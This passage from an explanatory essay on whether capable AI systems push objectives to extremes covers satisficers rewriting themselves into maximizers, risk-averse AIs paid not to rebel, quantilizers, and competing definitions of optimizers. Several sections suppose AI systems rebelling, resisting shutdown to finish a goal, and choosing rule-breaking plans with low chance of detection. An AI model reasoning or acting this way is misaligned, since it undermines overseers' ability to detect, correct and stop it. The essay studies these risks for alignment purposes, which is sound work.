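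If the standard is 0.95, both actions fall short. Action A scores −0.20 and action B scores −0.01, so the learner switches to B. But B's score gets worse as its share of trials grows, and once that share reaches five sixths, A's score is no worse than B's. The learner then alternates between them indefinitely. A standard meant to make a system stop searching can keep it searching if the system cannot meet that standard.

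### Whether a satisficer would stay one

The best-known objection to building satisficers is that they might turn themselves into maximizers. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an AI system that wants paperclips and is content once it expects at least nine, for example because it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If it can rewrite itself, one way to meet the standard is to become a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it can expect at least as many as a satisficer in the same position:

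E(U, given a maximizer) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer)

Here E is the expected value and U is the number of paperclips. Armstrong argues that it may also be easier for the system to rewrite itself than to work out a complicated plan, and concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

A reader supplied a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. If she were a maximizer, she would refuse the offer and so expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can meet her standard only by becoming a maximizer, or at least committing to behave like one.

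Other readers pointed out that, under the inequality, becoming a maximizer is one of several satisfactory options. A system that already meets its standard has no reason to change, and satisficing gives no rule for choosing between two ways of meeting it. A satisficer might prefer to make modest requests, because a grab for power could provoke opposition and fail. It could also remain a satisficer and build a maximizer to gather resources for it, and the maximizer might keep working after the satisficer had met its standard.

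Much of the dispute is about where the limit applies. Suppose a gamble has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is ten, so a system that caps the expected number at nine accepts the gamble. A system that counts at most nine paperclips in each outcome gives the gamble almost no value and strongly prefers nine paperclips for certain. Armstrong calls the second kind of system a maximizer with a bounded objective, and agrees that the disagreement about it is mostly about terminology.

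The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a problem with the second kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A system asked to make at least a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It may keep using resources to recount the paperclips, because its goal gives it no better use for those resources. Asking only for a 95% chance of success removes that incentive, but many plans would meet that threshold, and some of them could be extreme.

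*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a related design that keeps maximization but changes the objective. Developers would train AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so they would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. For example, if a system valued an amount of money at its square root, the $40 would be worth 6.3 and the gamble 5. People could then pay a misaligned system not to rebel.

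The payment needed to keep an AI system peaceful rises with the chance that its rebellion would succeed. Under the square-root rule, with a prize of $100, a system with a 50% chance of success needs just over $25, while one with a 90% chance needs just over $81. A comment on *Risk-averse AIs* compares the proposal to capitalist societies, where workers who find their pay satisfactory are less likely to rebel than slaves. The comparison argues from how people behave to how AI might, but it relies on what they want and how strong they are, and makes no assumption about search. In the same discussion, one of the proposal's authors was unsure whether developers could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse.

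### When thinking gets cheaper

Other versions of the argument start from the limited resources available for thinking. In *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) says that a rational agent with limited resources uses the procedure that best balances the value of its actions against the computation needed to choose them. He suggests that part of human intelligence is managing a brain that uses about as much energy as a light bulb.

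As with Weitzman's searcher, the limit on results lasts only as long as searching takes time and effort, and Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Making thinking easier can also remove a useful bias. Griffiths considers someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette by imagining a few possible outcomes. If the person imagined each outcome in proportion to its true probability, they could easily miss the fatal one. With so few samples, it is better to imagine extreme outcomes too often, even though this leads the person to overestimate how likely they are. A system that could work out the true probabilities would not need this shortcut, and would lack the extra caution about rare disasters that comes with it.

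But even if thinking used no resources, it could not improve results without limit. Grace notes that nobody can beat the best human players at noughts and crosses, and that chaotic systems such as the weather may be unpredictable beyond a certain point, however much one calculates. In other tasks, an AI system has to wait for experiments or for people to reply. These limits come from the task, so they apply to any system, including one that tries to get as much as it can.

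### When other people can intervene

People also hold back because others will stop them. Grace observes that particularly evil people mostly do nothing too objectionable, because doing so would not be in their interests. She then rewrites the argument for catastrophe with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, have powers far beyond any individual's and do not share all of humanity's values, yet people generally keep the problems corporations cause under control. One could answer that corporations are made of people, or are not intelligent or coherent enough to take over, but in Grace's view the argument about AI then has to include those differences as premises.

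The argument that AI will not be fanatical relies most on outside checks, which limit a system's results however it searches. As long as AI systems are too weak to defeat humanity, developers will delete any that cause obvious harm, so training should favour systems that avoid it. This assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that developers punish bad behaviour even when it is profitable. The argument's proponents accept that systems may still learn to cause small harms in secret.

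Such secrecy is easier when thinking takes little time or effort. Suppose a plan that breaks the rules gains 10 points if nobody notices and loses 50 if someone does. It is worth trying only if the chance of detection is below one in six. Someone who can think of only three such plans may find them all too risky, while a system that can compare a million may find one with a 1% chance of detection.

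Checks also tend to catch failures rather than excessive success. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) explains that people call someone to account after a failure or an undesirable outcome, which is different from a merely suboptimal one. People might not complain about a system that drove a proxy very high until they saw the damage. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems.

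Some of these checks are internal. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes much of human restraint to "Approval Reward", a brain signal that makes people feel good when others approve of them, or when they imagine that others would. The essay rejects the explanation that people are not smart or reflective enough to be ruthless. Approval Reward would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching, whereas the essay predicts that a robot rewarded whenever its owner notices it obeying a rule would learn to want to be noticed. Language models show some humanlike concern for approval because they imitate people, but a system trained mainly by reward would have it only if designers built it in, and they do not yet know how.

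### Staying near familiar plans

Approval may also explain why people seldom stray far from familiar plans. The same essay gives the example of someone who takes a highly paid job to give the money to charity. Many people assume this person is lying and really wants the money or status. Most people do not consider plans that would look this odd, including many that could exploit a flawed objective.

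Developers can impose a similar restriction on purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers. Its example of a maximizer is a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those that people have demonstrated, ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction, q (the best tenth if q is 10%). No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally.

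Suppose the quality of ordinary actions follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one action in a million is a disaster that may score very well:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average quality | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

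A quantilizer has to rank every action to find the best tenth exactly, so it can search exhaustively and still reach only a moderate result. The chess master does the opposite, searching few moves and reaching a strong result. Cheaper computing does not weaken the limit on a quantilizer if q and the range of actions stay the same.

That range has to be safe to begin with, and small risks add up. At 10%, a thousand decisions could bring the chance of disaster to about 1%. A reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* tries to do without a utility function altogether. Its supporters think picking at random between acceptable plans is too risky, and that explicit safety tests should decide instead.

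### Two definitions of an optimizer

AI researchers also disagree about whether "optimizer" should refer to a search or to its results. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because only its designer did any searching.

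In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system by what it brings about. It tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. One of his examples is a team of builders with materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back. A tree also qualifies because it keeps growing upwards after losing a branch, although it does not compare plans.

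The definitions give different results for some of the chess players described earlier. A novice who compares every legal move and usually loses meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer but fits Flint's poorly, because the novice has little tendency to win from a wide range of positions. A network that chooses each move in a single pass may not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, depending on how much it looks ahead internally. But the system made up of the network, a board and a weaker opponent can easily meet Flint's, because the network wins from many positions whatever the opponent tries.

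Hubinger and colleagues looked inside the system because one that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own may pursue that objective competently in situations unlike its training. They imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might head for red objects that are not doors. A designer who had watched only its behaviour in training could not have told whether it was aiming for doors or for red objects. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

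Flint's definition fits the worry about proxies better, since that worry concerns results. The definition also shows that a moderate target need not make a system easy to stop. The builders want only one house that matches the blueprint, but they will undo whatever interferes with it. An AI system with the goal of making only a few trillion paperclips could also come into conflict with anyone who might shut it down before it finished.

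### Extremes in chess and in the rest of life

Grandmasters' results also don't show that capable people push every objective to extremes. Chess has a clear and correct objective, to win within the rules, and grandmasters have given it years they could have spent on other things. Their near-optimal moves are weak evidence of how they choose a flat or raise their children.

Grace gives several reasons for doubting that ability in one area leads to extreme behaviour in general. A chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game has no reason to leave and gather resources for playing better chess. Grace wants a good romance, and taking over the universe would help a little, but the downsides make the idea laughable. She also says that people with evident cognitive gifts do not seem to have drastically more successful personal lives, and cites estimates that people with an IQ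 of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

These observations are only weak evidence about how hard people try. Grace calls the one about personal lives anecdotal. Income depends on luck and on what else people want from a job, and we can't measure how far a marriage falls short of the best one available, as we can with chess moves by using an engine. Able people may aim lower in private life than in chess, or they may aim just as high at something much harder to achieve.

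The people in these examples hold back because their horizons are short, going further would be difficult, and they have other things to do. Developers could keep an AI system's horizons short by giving it tasks that end soon. Difficulty becomes a weaker reason for restraint as systems become more powerful. Grace agrees that taking over would probably be easier for an AI system than for her, but she doubts that it would be easy enough to be worthwhile for most goals. Whether an AI system has other things to do depends on how people use it. A grandmaster has to stop playing to eat, sleep and see friends, while a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system on a single objective all day.
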